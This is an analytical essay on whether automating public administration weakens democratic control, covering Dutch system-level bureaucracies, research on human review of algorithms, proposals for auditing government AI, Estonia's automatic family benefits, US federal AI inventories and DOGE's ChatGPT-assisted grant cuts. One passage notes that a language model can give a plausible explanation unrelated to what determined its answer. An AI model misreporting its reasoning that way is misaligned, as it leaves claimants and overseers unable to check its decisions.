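A minister who wants to please voters still needs an agency to carry out the policy. The argument that elections bind a government, whoever pays for it, mostly assumes that the agency will do so. Some scholars of public administration think automation weakens this step. In their view, elections continue and ministers keep their legal powers, but the choices that decide people's cases pass to software designers, who are unknown to voters and whom politicians rarely supervise.

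### From street level to system level

The idea comes from a Dutch study, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002), which traced how large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases changed as they computerised. Such an agency starts as a street-level bureaucracy, in which the officials who meet citizens judge how the rules apply to them. It becomes a screen-level bureaucracy when officials handle cases through software that takes in facts on fixed forms and proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the people who design it judge how the rules apply. An official looks at a case only if the citizen complains or objects. Bovens and Zouridis do not claim that teaching, nursing or policing has changed in this way.

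Dutch student grants went through all of these stages. At first, officials who knew most of the students decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and each time they took over a step, the agency had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on the computer decided applications from forms that staff typed in. Later, students entered the data themselves, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

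Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, and a driver who didn't pay the fine might persuade a prosecutor to lower it or drop the case. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. The law no longer allows a prosecutor to reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing. Drivers can still appeal, though few do. The first penalty notices didn't give the collection agency's telephone number.

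Changes in the law, approved by elected politicians, removed much of the discretion in both cases, so software was not the only cause. Bovens and Zouridis accept this, but they say nobody openly debated whether the transformation as a whole was desirable.

People in the agencies still had to use judgement to define vague terms and decide which databases to connect. When designers turned the student finance law into an algorithm, they interpreted its rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis regard such choices as a form of lawmaking, and they ask to whom the designers are accountable for them.

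They propose that before a new rule takes effect, parliament should see which policy choices will be involved in turning it into software. Agencies would report on their systems, and the national audit office or a new authority could inspect them. For people whom the rules fit badly, they suggest hardship clauses, panels of citizens, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at a case on request. Agencies would also publish their decision trees, so that anyone could check a decision and challenge a bad rule in court. Publication is probably the most useful of these measures because it lets outsiders find a mistake that affects everyone, although an agency can publish only the rules it can find.

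### Rules that even experts couldn't isolate

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, examined two more Dutch agencies and concluded that the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable" in both. Programmers had been adding to the agencies' old software for years, so even IT experts couldn't separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process.

One of the agencies pays child benefit to just under two million claimants. When a municipality registers a birth, the agency's system prepares an application that the parents only have to check. In 2014 the computer made 77% of the decisions. Officials made the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud or because the case was international and data were missing. The other agency, the tax administration, receives about 11 million income tax returns a year. The computer decides about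 90% of them and also determines which ones officials see, using preset fraud rules to pick out the rest.

The links between agencies have multiplied since 2002. The tax administration's income figures go into a national database that other bodies use to decide means-tested payments. An error can therefore spread, and it may be hard to undo. In some systems, officials who withdraw a decision can't delete the code that recorded it, only add a note that it is wrong.

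After several costly failures of large systems, agencies had also turned to small teams of engineers who keep proposing modest changes to software. The agency that collects traffic fines put its developers in a separate building and left them free to come up with ideas. Data analysts had also gained influence by looking for patterns that suggest fraud or show which debts are worth chasing.

A minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application or link. Zouridis and colleagues don't report how often ministers or managers refuse, and they say that nobody has systematically studied whether democratic checks on developers have become stronger. They have good evidence that discretion moved to designers, but weaker evidence that voters lost control of it as a result, because voters never had much control over caseworkers.

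### One number for "reasonable living costs"

Suppose a law entitles people on low incomes to a monthly payment that raises their income to the level of their "reasonable living costs". The legislators chose "reasonable" because they couldn't foresee every household's circumstances. A caseworker can apply the word by asking about rent, heating and medicine, but a conventional program needs a number or a formula.

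A policy adviser on the design team finds a household spending survey and takes the average for a single person, £1,112 a month. The programmer rounds it to £1,100. Anyone living alone on £1,000 a month now gets £100. A woman on the same income who has arthritis, and has to keep the heating on and take taxis, may need £1,250. A caseworker could have paid her £250, but the program pays her £100.

If 200,000 people receive the payment, using £1,150 instead of £1,100 would cost another £120 million a year. Ministers usually want to make decisions of that size themselves, but this one has not been told that there is a decision to make. The figure will also go out of date. If prices rise by 3% a year, the same living costs will come to about £1,275 after five years, and the program will keep using £1,100 until someone changes it.

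The minister formally chose the £1,100 figure by approving the system, but in practice the adviser chose it, with help from a programmer who preferred round numbers. Parliament could have objected if the figure had appeared in the bill or in regulations, and claimants' organisations could have objected if the agency had published it. Caseworkers would probably have objected if the designers had asked them. The woman can appeal, but first she has to discover that the figure is a general assumption and not a finding about her. In its letter, the agency may tell her only that it has assessed her reasonable living costs. The figure is in a settings file, and the reason for it is in an email that the adviser may not have kept.

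The designers could easily have pointed out the gap in the law, the minister could have set a figure in regulations, with a yearly increase, and parliament could have voted on it. Voters would then have had more control than they had when 500 caseworkers each applied their own unwritten idea of "reasonable".

A language model could apply the word "reasonable" using guidance in its prompt (the agency's written instructions), so the designers wouldn't have to choose a number. But the model's own tendencies would then help determine what counted as reasonable. The wording of the prompt could affect every case, and so could the supplier's next update, even if the agency had changed nothing.

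### Along the chain of delegation

Voters might gain from automation, because a single published rule is easier to argue about in an election than the habits of thousands of caseworkers. But if the rule exists only in unpublished code, no party can campaign against it.

In principle, automated systems can apply a law exactly as parliament enacted it, provided the law is precise. But Zouridis and colleagues report that governments also adapt laws and harmonise legal concepts to suit the systems, which gives the designers influence over the legislature. If parliament wanted to restore individual judgement, an agency might no longer have the staff for it. The Dutch collection agency, for example, would not have been equipped to consider a missing traffic sign even if the law had allowed it.

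Connected systems make it harder to tell which minister is responsible for a decision. If the tax administration's definition of income determines who gets a benefit, the minister for benefits has to defend refusals that result from another minister's definition.

The link between ministers and agencies probably changes most. Caseworkers used to treat an instruction as guidance and interpret it case by case, but now designers interpret it once, when they choose a piece of data to stand for each legal concept, write the conditions, decide what happens when data are missing, and test the result. Few ministers could understand the code, but they can ask for a list of the assumptions, the outcomes for a set of test cases, and an estimate of who gains and loses from each change. A minister who asks for all of these might control an agency more closely than any predecessor did. One who doesn't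 may see little except production figures because, according to Zouridis and colleagues, managers in system-level agencies check only the quantity of decisions.

Closer control also carries a danger. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. They warn that an agency that replaced these officials with AI could be much less able to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones.

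Policymakers also need to learn from front-line staff how the rules work in practice. A caseworker who meets the tenth applicant with the same unforeseen problem can mention it to a supervisor. Zouridis and colleagues describe research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that IT replaced personal contact between front-line staff and the agency's lawyers, policymakers and managers with reports and written instructions. Reports can miss unforeseen problems because they cover only what their designers thought to include.

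Once caseworkers no longer see the hard cases, an agency learns about a bad rule mainly from people who object. Agencies could find some of the bad rules that objections don't reveal by having staff investigate a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

### Whether a human reviewer restores control

One remedy is to have an official check the software's decisions, and many laws already require this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction that an agency can get round by having someone rubber-stamp the results. Fourteen emphasised the official's discretion. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

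Most of the research that Green reviews suggests people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged three times as many correct as actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake with risk scores, often overriding recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, explaining the algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

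Even a fairly careful reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose software gets 300 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes but wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions will remove 150 errors and add 194. As the software improves, it becomes harder for the reviewer to remove more errors than they add.

Other experiments found less deference to algorithms, but found that people accepted advice that fitted their existing beliefs. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a realistic mock system for predictive policing on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. In two separate experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no sign of deferring to an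 algorithm more than to a human expert. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers like these would correct some of the software's errors but accept those that fitted their prejudices.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Green cites, found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool. The paper also collects earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on software, while having to answer for their decisions makes them less likely to do so. Green adds that it helps to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. This suggests that review can work if an agency gives it enough time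 and attention, but an agency that automates to save money has a reason not to.

These experiments tested scores, matches and predictions, so their findings may not apply to language models that also draft the reasons for a decision. Written reasons might help a reviewer find a mistake by comparing them with the case file, but they might also persuade a hurried reviewer to accept the mistake.

Reviewers can also be blamed for other people's choices. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green therefore wants scrutiny of the decision to use an algorithm at all. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm in a public report, including experimental evidence that staff could oversee it. The public or an elected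 body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. This would let voters' representatives refuse a system before it harmed anyone, though councillors without technical advice might approve whatever the agency proposed.

### What the inspectors said, and the case for uniform rules

A survey of Dutch food and product safety inspectors only weakly supports the claim that automation takes away officials' discretion. In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors, 82 of whom used INSPECT, a system that generated a verdict from their observations. INSPECT users felt they had slightly less discretion than the others, but a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the system had no effect. They also reported applying the rules more strictly and taking more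 account of other people's opinions, including colleagues', but how much discretion they felt they had didn't explain either difference.

These results are evidence against the idea that all automation displaces human judgement. They are less relevant to system-level agencies, because inspectors using INSPECT still visited restaurants and slaughterhouses, entered what they saw, and could depart from the verdict with a supervisor's permission. A survey of officials also can't include those an agency no longer employs. De Boer and Raaphorst measured perceived freedom with a single question, which asked whether the enforcement policy felt like a harness and didn't mention the software. The end of INSPECT may be more relevant to democratic control. In April 2019 the responsible minister announced that she had stopped its development, but her reasons were its cost and poor management, not how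 it decided cases.

Bovens and Zouridis themselves offer a better argument against the pessimists. A legislature passes one law, but thousands of caseworkers then apply it differently. One may decide that girls need less money because they can sew, a rule that voters never chose. Code applies the same rule to everyone, so an agency's decisions can match the law almost exactly. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. Uniform rules also make courts more effective, because one ruling against an algorithm can change every later decision.

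Schmitz and Bryson argue that gaps in responsibility result from how people design systems and institutions, and that agencies can avoid them. They want agencies to keep a clear line of human accountability up to elected officials, make sure that staff can verify that a system works properly, and use AI only where it doesn't damage the agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. An agency run like this could be easier to understand than one that depends on caseworkers' unrecorded judgements. But the Dutch agencies had decades to build such systems and ended up with rules that their own experts couldn't extract.

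The case for uniform code is convincing when the legislature has already settled the question. A computer applies a fixed speeding fine more faithfully than a lenient police officer does. But a legislature that writes "reasonable" into a law is asking for judgement, and a program that allows everyone £1,100 is consistent but does not exercise that judgement.

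## The view that AI can make governments more responsive

People who expect AI to make governments more responsive compare it with government as it works now, including the queues and confusing letters. A patient caseworker may well judge a claim better than a program does, but many claimants never meet such a caseworker.

The law professor Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes this comparison for the United States. The Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year, and a refused claimant may get only a standard letter citing obscure regulations. Some of its thousands of adjudicators may be biased, and appeals against individual decisions do little to correct that. Making rules is slow. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number when it revised its limit on fine particle pollution in 2024. It had to process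 700,000 public comments, and its explanation ran to 200 pages, although the law asks for a "concise general statement".

Some other figures that supporters use are weaker. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, put the cost of compliance and reporting in the European Union at up to 3.5% of GDP, but that figure comes from a 2006 European Commission document. They also report that 94% of British civil servants encounter inefficient processes, a figure from Appian, a company that sells automation software. The backlog at Britain's social security tribunal is better evidence that something needs to change.

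### Capability at the price of accountability

Caputo thinks American government has had the same problem since 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Judges and legislators couldn't work out what a reasonable freight rate was, so they left it to experts, but then they couldn't easily tell whether the experts were right. Courts settled for checking that the commission had gathered evidence and followed a fair procedure.

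As government took on the Depression and later environmental science, agencies became more capable and harder for outsiders to understand, and each time the law came to require more records and reasons from them. During the deliberations over a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Eventually, few people could understand the paperwork that was supposed to explain what agencies did.

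Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to simplify government. In 2024 the court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The decisions make it clearer who is responsible, but they don't give judges more expertise in technical subjects such as atmospheric chemistry.

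AI might offer another way to make government easier to check, because both agencies and their overseers can use it. An agency could use a model to process a large amount of evidence, and a court or a congressional committee could use one to find the assumptions on which the agency's conclusion depends. If reading a complicated decision took little effort, outsiders could check it without government having to become simpler first.

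Caputo is most hopeful about using AI to decide large numbers of individual claims, where he thinks officials mostly match facts to fixed criteria. He expects less from it in technical rulemaking, because it can't remove scientific uncertainty, and he doesn't want it to settle conflicts of values at all. He counts disability benefits among the low-discretion decisions, but the PIP test leaves officials plenty to judge.

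### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a Model and System Dossier for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases, so that those decisions can be reviewed. The dossier would explain what the system does, what data it uses and whether a person reviews its output. It would also contain test results, including results for different groups of people, along with records of attempts to make the system fail and a plan for detecting whether its performance declines. A change log would record every update. The agency would name the officials responsible and state what it may inspect under its contract with the supplier.

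Suppose an agency uses a model to decide 400,000 disability claims a year. After an update, the approval rate falls from 52% to 47%, which means 20,000 more refusals a year, although neither the law nor the guidance has changed. A claimant who appealed would normally see only her own refusal. With the Dossier, her lawyer could find the update in the change log, compare test results from before and after it, and check whether the agency had tested the model on people whose conditions vary from day to day.

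The court would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the model properly, and whether independent auditors had confirmed this. If so, it would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable, unless the claimant could point to a specific flaw. The court wouldn't need to understand how the model works. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". He would also require public notice of any update that substantially changed who gets approved or why, and a formal rule change if the update had in effect rewritten the rule.

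If such a case succeeded, the court could order the agency to correct the system but let the 400,000 decisions stand, since cancelling them all could leave people who were rightly paid uncertain about their payments. Caputo thinks cancellation may be necessary, however, if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

A legislature could use the same file before anyone sued. Committee staff could ask who authorised the update, how often human reviewers had overridden the model, and what the supplier had refused to disclose. Caputo also wants Congress's support agencies to run their own AI tools to examine the records behind major rules. Staff could then ask, for example, whether a rule's benefits would still exceed its costs if the agency gave more weight to harm in the distant future.

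All this adds procedure, which is a problem for Caputo's argument because he thinks procedure already severely hampers government. He responds that one audit can cover many decisions. Auditing a system that decides a million claims may cost little more than auditing one that decides 100,000, whereas the cost of having people review every claim would rise tenfold. This saving could disappear if models became harder to audit as they became more complex, or if suppliers updated them every few weeks. Caputo accepts that his proposal will have failed if audit costs rise in step with complexity.

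The Dossier also has to describe the system truthfully. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer. Caputo suggests checking the explanation's citations against the case file and testing its claimed reasons on similar cases, which would catch some false explanations but not all.

### Government by outcome

Caputo would keep most of the existing machinery and make it easier to inspect, while Ilves and colleagues want to replace much of it. They think AI agents could work towards results that officials specify, instead of following a fixed sequence of steps. Officials might direct one agent to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards, and another to decide routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Officials would supervise the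 agents and handle the hardest cases.

If the benefits agent decided a million claims and only just met its target, it would get nearly 30,000 wrong. That could still be a great improvement on the current service, depending on how many mistakes officials make now and whether the new mistakes fall on people who can appeal.

Ilves and colleagues also imagine legislators setting broad goals while agents continually adjust the detailed rules. The agents would learn from appeals, from how long cases take to resolve, and perhaps from signs of emotion in people's online dealings with government. Such a system, they write, "need not be less democratic". It could respond faster than a legislature that revisits a benefit formula once a decade. But people who never apply, or who give up before appealing, wouldn't produce the signals the agents learn from. And if an agent could change the £1,100 figure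 for reasonable living costs every month, voters would struggle to say which version they objected to.

To keep such a system accountable, Ilves and colleagues suggest logging the reasoning behind every decision, letting people contest high-risk ones, publishing error rates, and tying each agent to a responsible person or institution. Estonia's government has announced a plan to make this link by giving AI agents digital identities. The Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* explains that these would make clear whom an agent acts for and who is ultimately responsible. Ilves and colleagues leave open whether citizens' right to deal with a person should be absolute or come with a longer wait or a fee, though a fee would deter the poorest claimants most.

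### Family benefits without an application

*The Agentic State* also calls for proactive services, in which the state identifies what someone is entitled to and offers or pays it without waiting for an application. This would cut both the learning costs and the compliance costs of claiming. Estonia has done something close to it for new parents since 2019. It works like this:

1. Parents register the birth and the child's name in the population register.
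2. The new entry prompts the Social Insurance Board's system to check official records for the facts that matter under the law, such as custody, citizenship and residence permits.
3. If the parents qualify, the Board emails them an offer.
4. A parent logs in to the Board's website and accepts it.

The Board's head, Egon Veermäe, said in ERR News' *Parents no longer have to apply for family benefits* that the state shouldn't have to ask again for information it already has. The headline slightly overstates the change, because West Tallinn Central Hospital tells parents that they still have to accept the offer. But accepting an offer is much easier than finding out about several benefits and applying for each.

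The change also benefited officials. One application could previously take them up to 65 minutes, according to *Estonia moves towards a seamless society with proactive public services*, though this is an account by Nortal, a software company, and not a neutral source. OECD OPSI's *Child life event* says the Board designed the service with expectant and new parents, three hospitals and two local governments. An earlier text of Riigi Teataja's *Family Benefits Act* requires an application unless a specific exception applies, so legislators also had to decide whether to allow payments to people who hadn't applied.

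The law now also covers parents whose child is stillborn. Since April 2022, the health information system has passed information about the stillbirth to the Board, which checks it and tells the parents about their right to childbirth allowance and parental benefit, so they don't have to find out on their own while grieving.

People whose circumstances fit the registers less well benefit less from the automatic service. The automatic notice goes to parents of children born in Estonia who meet the legal conditions, according to Global Estonian's *How can I apply for family benefits and what documents are required*. Families from outside the European Union receive benefits only until their residence permits expire and have to reapply after each extension. If family members' permits expire on different dates, they have to submit a new form each time, according to the Estonian Social Insurance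 Board's *Family benefits for non-EU arrivals*. Even in Tallinn, parents have to apply separately for the city's birth allowance within six months.

Estonia's service is good evidence that a government can remove much of the administrative burden of claiming, but weaker evidence about AI. The service needs reliable registers and fixed rules, and births are unusually easy to record. The Board could not learn from a register, for example, how many bad weeks a woman with arthritis had last winter.

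Ilves and colleagues think AI could extend this kind of help to more complicated situations. If someone wrote that a storm had damaged their house, for example, an agent would file the insurance claim, apply for relief funds and book an inspection. Designing services by hand for each major life event has cost millions of euros even in Estonia, so a system that could assemble them as needed might help people in situations nobody has designed a service for. There would also be far more opportunities for the system to misinterpret what people need.

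### Listening to thousands of people at once

Governments also struggle to process what people tell them. Most comments on a major American rule are copies of form letters, and officials tend to prioritize comments that threaten a lawsuit. Caputo suggests using AI at each stage of the comment process. A chatbot would explain the proposal, cite the documents behind it, and help people describe how the rule would affect them. Another system would group the comments by the issues they raise so that the agency could answer every significant objection. The system would count form letters as a sign of how many people cared, without treating each one as new evidence.

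The UK government has built a tool called Consult for the grouping stage and tested it by comparing its results with those of officials who sorted the same responses. Such comparisons are useful, but a high rate of agreement can hide a serious failure. Suppose 60 of 10,000 respondents point out that a new benefit test ignores conditions that vary from day to day. A tool that missed all 60 could still match the officials' judgment of whether the objection was present for 99.4% of responses. Evaluators should therefore also check how many rare objections the tool finds, especially those that reveal a mistake in the proposal.

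AI can also help people deliberate together. In the best-known early experiment, the "Habermas Machine" of 2024, a language model took the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement that its members might all accept. Participants tended to prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. This is encouraging evidence that AI can draft such statements well, but people can like a statement because it is vague, and no government had promised to act on the results.

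Later research examines what a model would need to do in a real deliberation. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with several chapters on this. Veri and colleagues ask whether language models can hold a consistent view of the arguments in a discussion and weigh trade-offs as human participants do. Sharoff points out that deliberation favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and proposes using AI to turn everyday experience into arguments that others will recognise. A woman who writes "some days I can't hold a cup" might then get as much attention as a charity's policy officer, provided the model didn't change her meaning.

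The handbook's evidence from actual votes mostly concerns how votes are counted. Pournaras reports that fairer voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere gave more voters a winning option they had supported, and spread the benefits more evenly across the city. These methods also reduced the effect of biases in AI voting assistants. The main gain came from a better voting rule, which a city could adopt without AI.

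### Hearing people and acting on what they say

A government can understand public opinion perfectly and still ignore it. A minister might use an excellent summary of the objections to work out which groups are too weak to cause trouble. Caputo concedes that AI can't make members of Congress supervise an agency if they would rather leave it alone and blame it for unpopular results.

Whoever runs the summarising system also has considerable power over what a government hears. An agency could have its chatbot emphasise a proposal's benefits and play down its drawbacks. A tool that filed those 60 objections under "general concerns about assessment" would hide them without deleting any responses. This could happen by accident if the designer just wanted a short list of themes.

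Supporters can fairly reply that officials already make these choices, usually without recording them. An agency could publish the responses and the method it used to group them, so that a charity could analyze them itself and look for missing objections. Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives with their strongest arguments, have an independent body check samples of the chatbot's answers, and let people challenge a decision in court if the agency had biased the explanation. He would also require checks that comments came from real people, because AI makes it easy to fake large numbers of them.

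Their reply about inaction is weaker, though it has some force. When reading 700,000 comments takes years, a minister can plausibly claim not to have noticed an objection. If the agency has published the objection and its answer, the minister has to defend ignoring it. This makes doing nothing politically riskier, but only where an opposition party, a journalist or a court can use the record. Whether AI makes governments more responsive therefore depends heavily on the elections and laws that are already supposed to bind them.

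## How much of government is automated, and how fast it has grown

The four views all concern a government that does much of its work with software, but it is hard to say how close any government is to that. Most published counts cover projects that use AI, and rarely record how many decisions those projects affect or whether an official could realistically decide otherwise.

### The American inventory

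The United States has one of the fullest public records of government AI use, because federal agencies must list their uses every year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines these lists, and its 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings Institution, 2026) puts the 2023 total at 710, so the number of entries grew about fivefold in two years.

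Estimates of the growth in 2025 differ. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 entries in 2024, while Brookings gives 69%. Brookings's percentages for 2024 imply a total of about 2,130 entries that year, so the two probably used different versions of the 2024 list.

Some of the growth came from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency hadn't changed its use of AI much, but had started to include research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the federal total would have risen by about half, using the higher figure for 2024.

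The tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), was similarly slow to list its AI uses. Its list grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. But 42 of the 126 had begun before June 2022, so the actual number of these uses at most tripled in three years. That is still rapid growth, though much slower than the twelvefold growth of the list.

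The inventory also leaves a lot out. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt. The IRS could withhold 65 of its 126 uses from the public because they were sensitive or were research. GAO found that even the agency's internal list was missing tools for building criminal cases. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. The one it published in March 2026 listed seven uses, none close to full operation.

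Entries vary enormously in size. Some agencies listed ordinary statistics packages, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial products together. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot. A chatbot that 10,000 people use every day may therefore add less to the total than a few small experiments.

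Generative AI, which produces text and images, has spread faster than other kinds of AI. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total AI uses roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. This comparison is better than most because it covers the same 11 agencies in both years, although changes in the reporting rules could still affect it.

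### Pilots, advice and decisions

Only about half of the entries for 2025 had moved beyond planning and development. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a recorded stage were pilots or had not started, and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9% of the total. If the entries with no recorded stage resemble the others, roughly 1,100 to 1,300 systems were in regular operation.

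Many of these uses involve office work, but others directly affect people's lives. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half, support services and benefit claims. The Justice Department listed 170 uses for law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 for health care. These figures also include pilots and planned uses.

For a voter or claimant, the important distinction is whether software advises or decides. The inventory comes closest to recording this with a label for risky uses, but the label's definition changed between the last two editions. In 2024, under President Biden, agencies had to flag systems that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety, and they flagged 351. For 2025, the Trump administration asked about "high-impact" systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. Agencies flagged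 445, but the inventory had grown, so these were a smaller share of the total.

The narrower definition lets agencies remove a system's risk label by saying that its output isn't the principal basis for a decision. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their label, including tools that help the FBI sort incoming threats. Agencies gave that reason in more than half of these cases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label from uses for that reason, whereas Customs and Border Protection kept it on tools whose output was not the sole basis for action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

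Friedler's test would identify more systems, but it wouldn't separate a tool that officials consult from one that they routinely follow. Agencies could tell the two apart by testing whether staff catch planted mistakes. For more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, agencies hadn't published all the required information on basic safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

An inventory of AI can also miss automation that has been running for decades. The Dutch system that decides most income tax returns might appear in an American-style inventory as one entry or none. The share of decisions that software makes would measure automation much better than the number of projects, but these inventories don't include it.

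### Counts from Britain and the OECD

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed central government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that replied, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The survey asked each body about its own use, so one with a single small tool counted the same as one that had automated a major service.

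A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records, as of January 2025, in the official register where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. That number measures compliance more than automation, since a department can run a system without registering it. The two British figures can't be compared to show a trend, because the first counts organisations and the second counts published records.

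The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, examined 200 examples across 11 functions of government in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found more of them in public services and justice than in areas such as tax administration and policy evaluation. The examples were not a random sample, so the shortage of tax cases doesn't show that tax agencies use little AI. The Dutch tax system suggests that they automate a lot, at least for older kinds of automation. Tax agencies also have good reason not to disclose how they choose whom to audit.

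### DOGE

An annual inventory can't keep up with a programme that changes within weeks, such as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending and staff, partly through technology. The federal workforce shrank quickly. Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, estimated in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees would leave that year and 68,000 would join. Few of the cuts followed a demonstration that software could do the work, so they are poor evidence of how much work AI had taken over.

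DOGE used AI mostly to decide what to cut. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, software engineer Sahil Lavingia had to help review tens of thousands of contracts under an order with a 30-day deadline. He told ProPublica that he finished the first version of a review tool on his second day, with AI writing some of the code. The tool labeled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if it classified them as expendable. Experts who examined its code and prompts for ProPublica found serious flaws, including its reliance on older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task.

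The department says that its own staff reviewed every decision several times. According to ProPublica, it reported ending nearly 600 contracts after DOGE's review but refused to give lawmakers the details. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how often staff rejected the tool's recommendations.

A lawsuit over humanities grants exposed far more. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. The federal judge in the case, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony:

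1. NEH staff rated recent grants as low, medium or high, or as "not applicable", according to how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects that the president had ordered agencies to stop funding.
2. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, set out to find more grants to end. Neither had worked in government or given out grants before.
3. Fox took the short descriptions of grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and put a question about each to ChatGPT: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither man read the applications.
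4. Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings and gave the resulting lists to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know that ChatGPT had supplied any of the reasons.
5. McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI. McMahon found that DOGE, and not McDonald, decided which grants to end.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. "Relate at all" is a very low standard, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show when a connection is trivial. But DOGE could have done much the same without ChatGPT, since Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". ChatGPT mainly added a separate written reason for each grant, which made the list look as if someone had considered the projects individually.

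Formally, the model only advised. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that McDonald, who headed the agency, sent the termination letters. An official describing the process on a form could truthfully have written that a person made the final decision. Brookings points out that the federal inventory doesn't account for AI deployed through DOGE, so it is little help in such cases.

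In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected that argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

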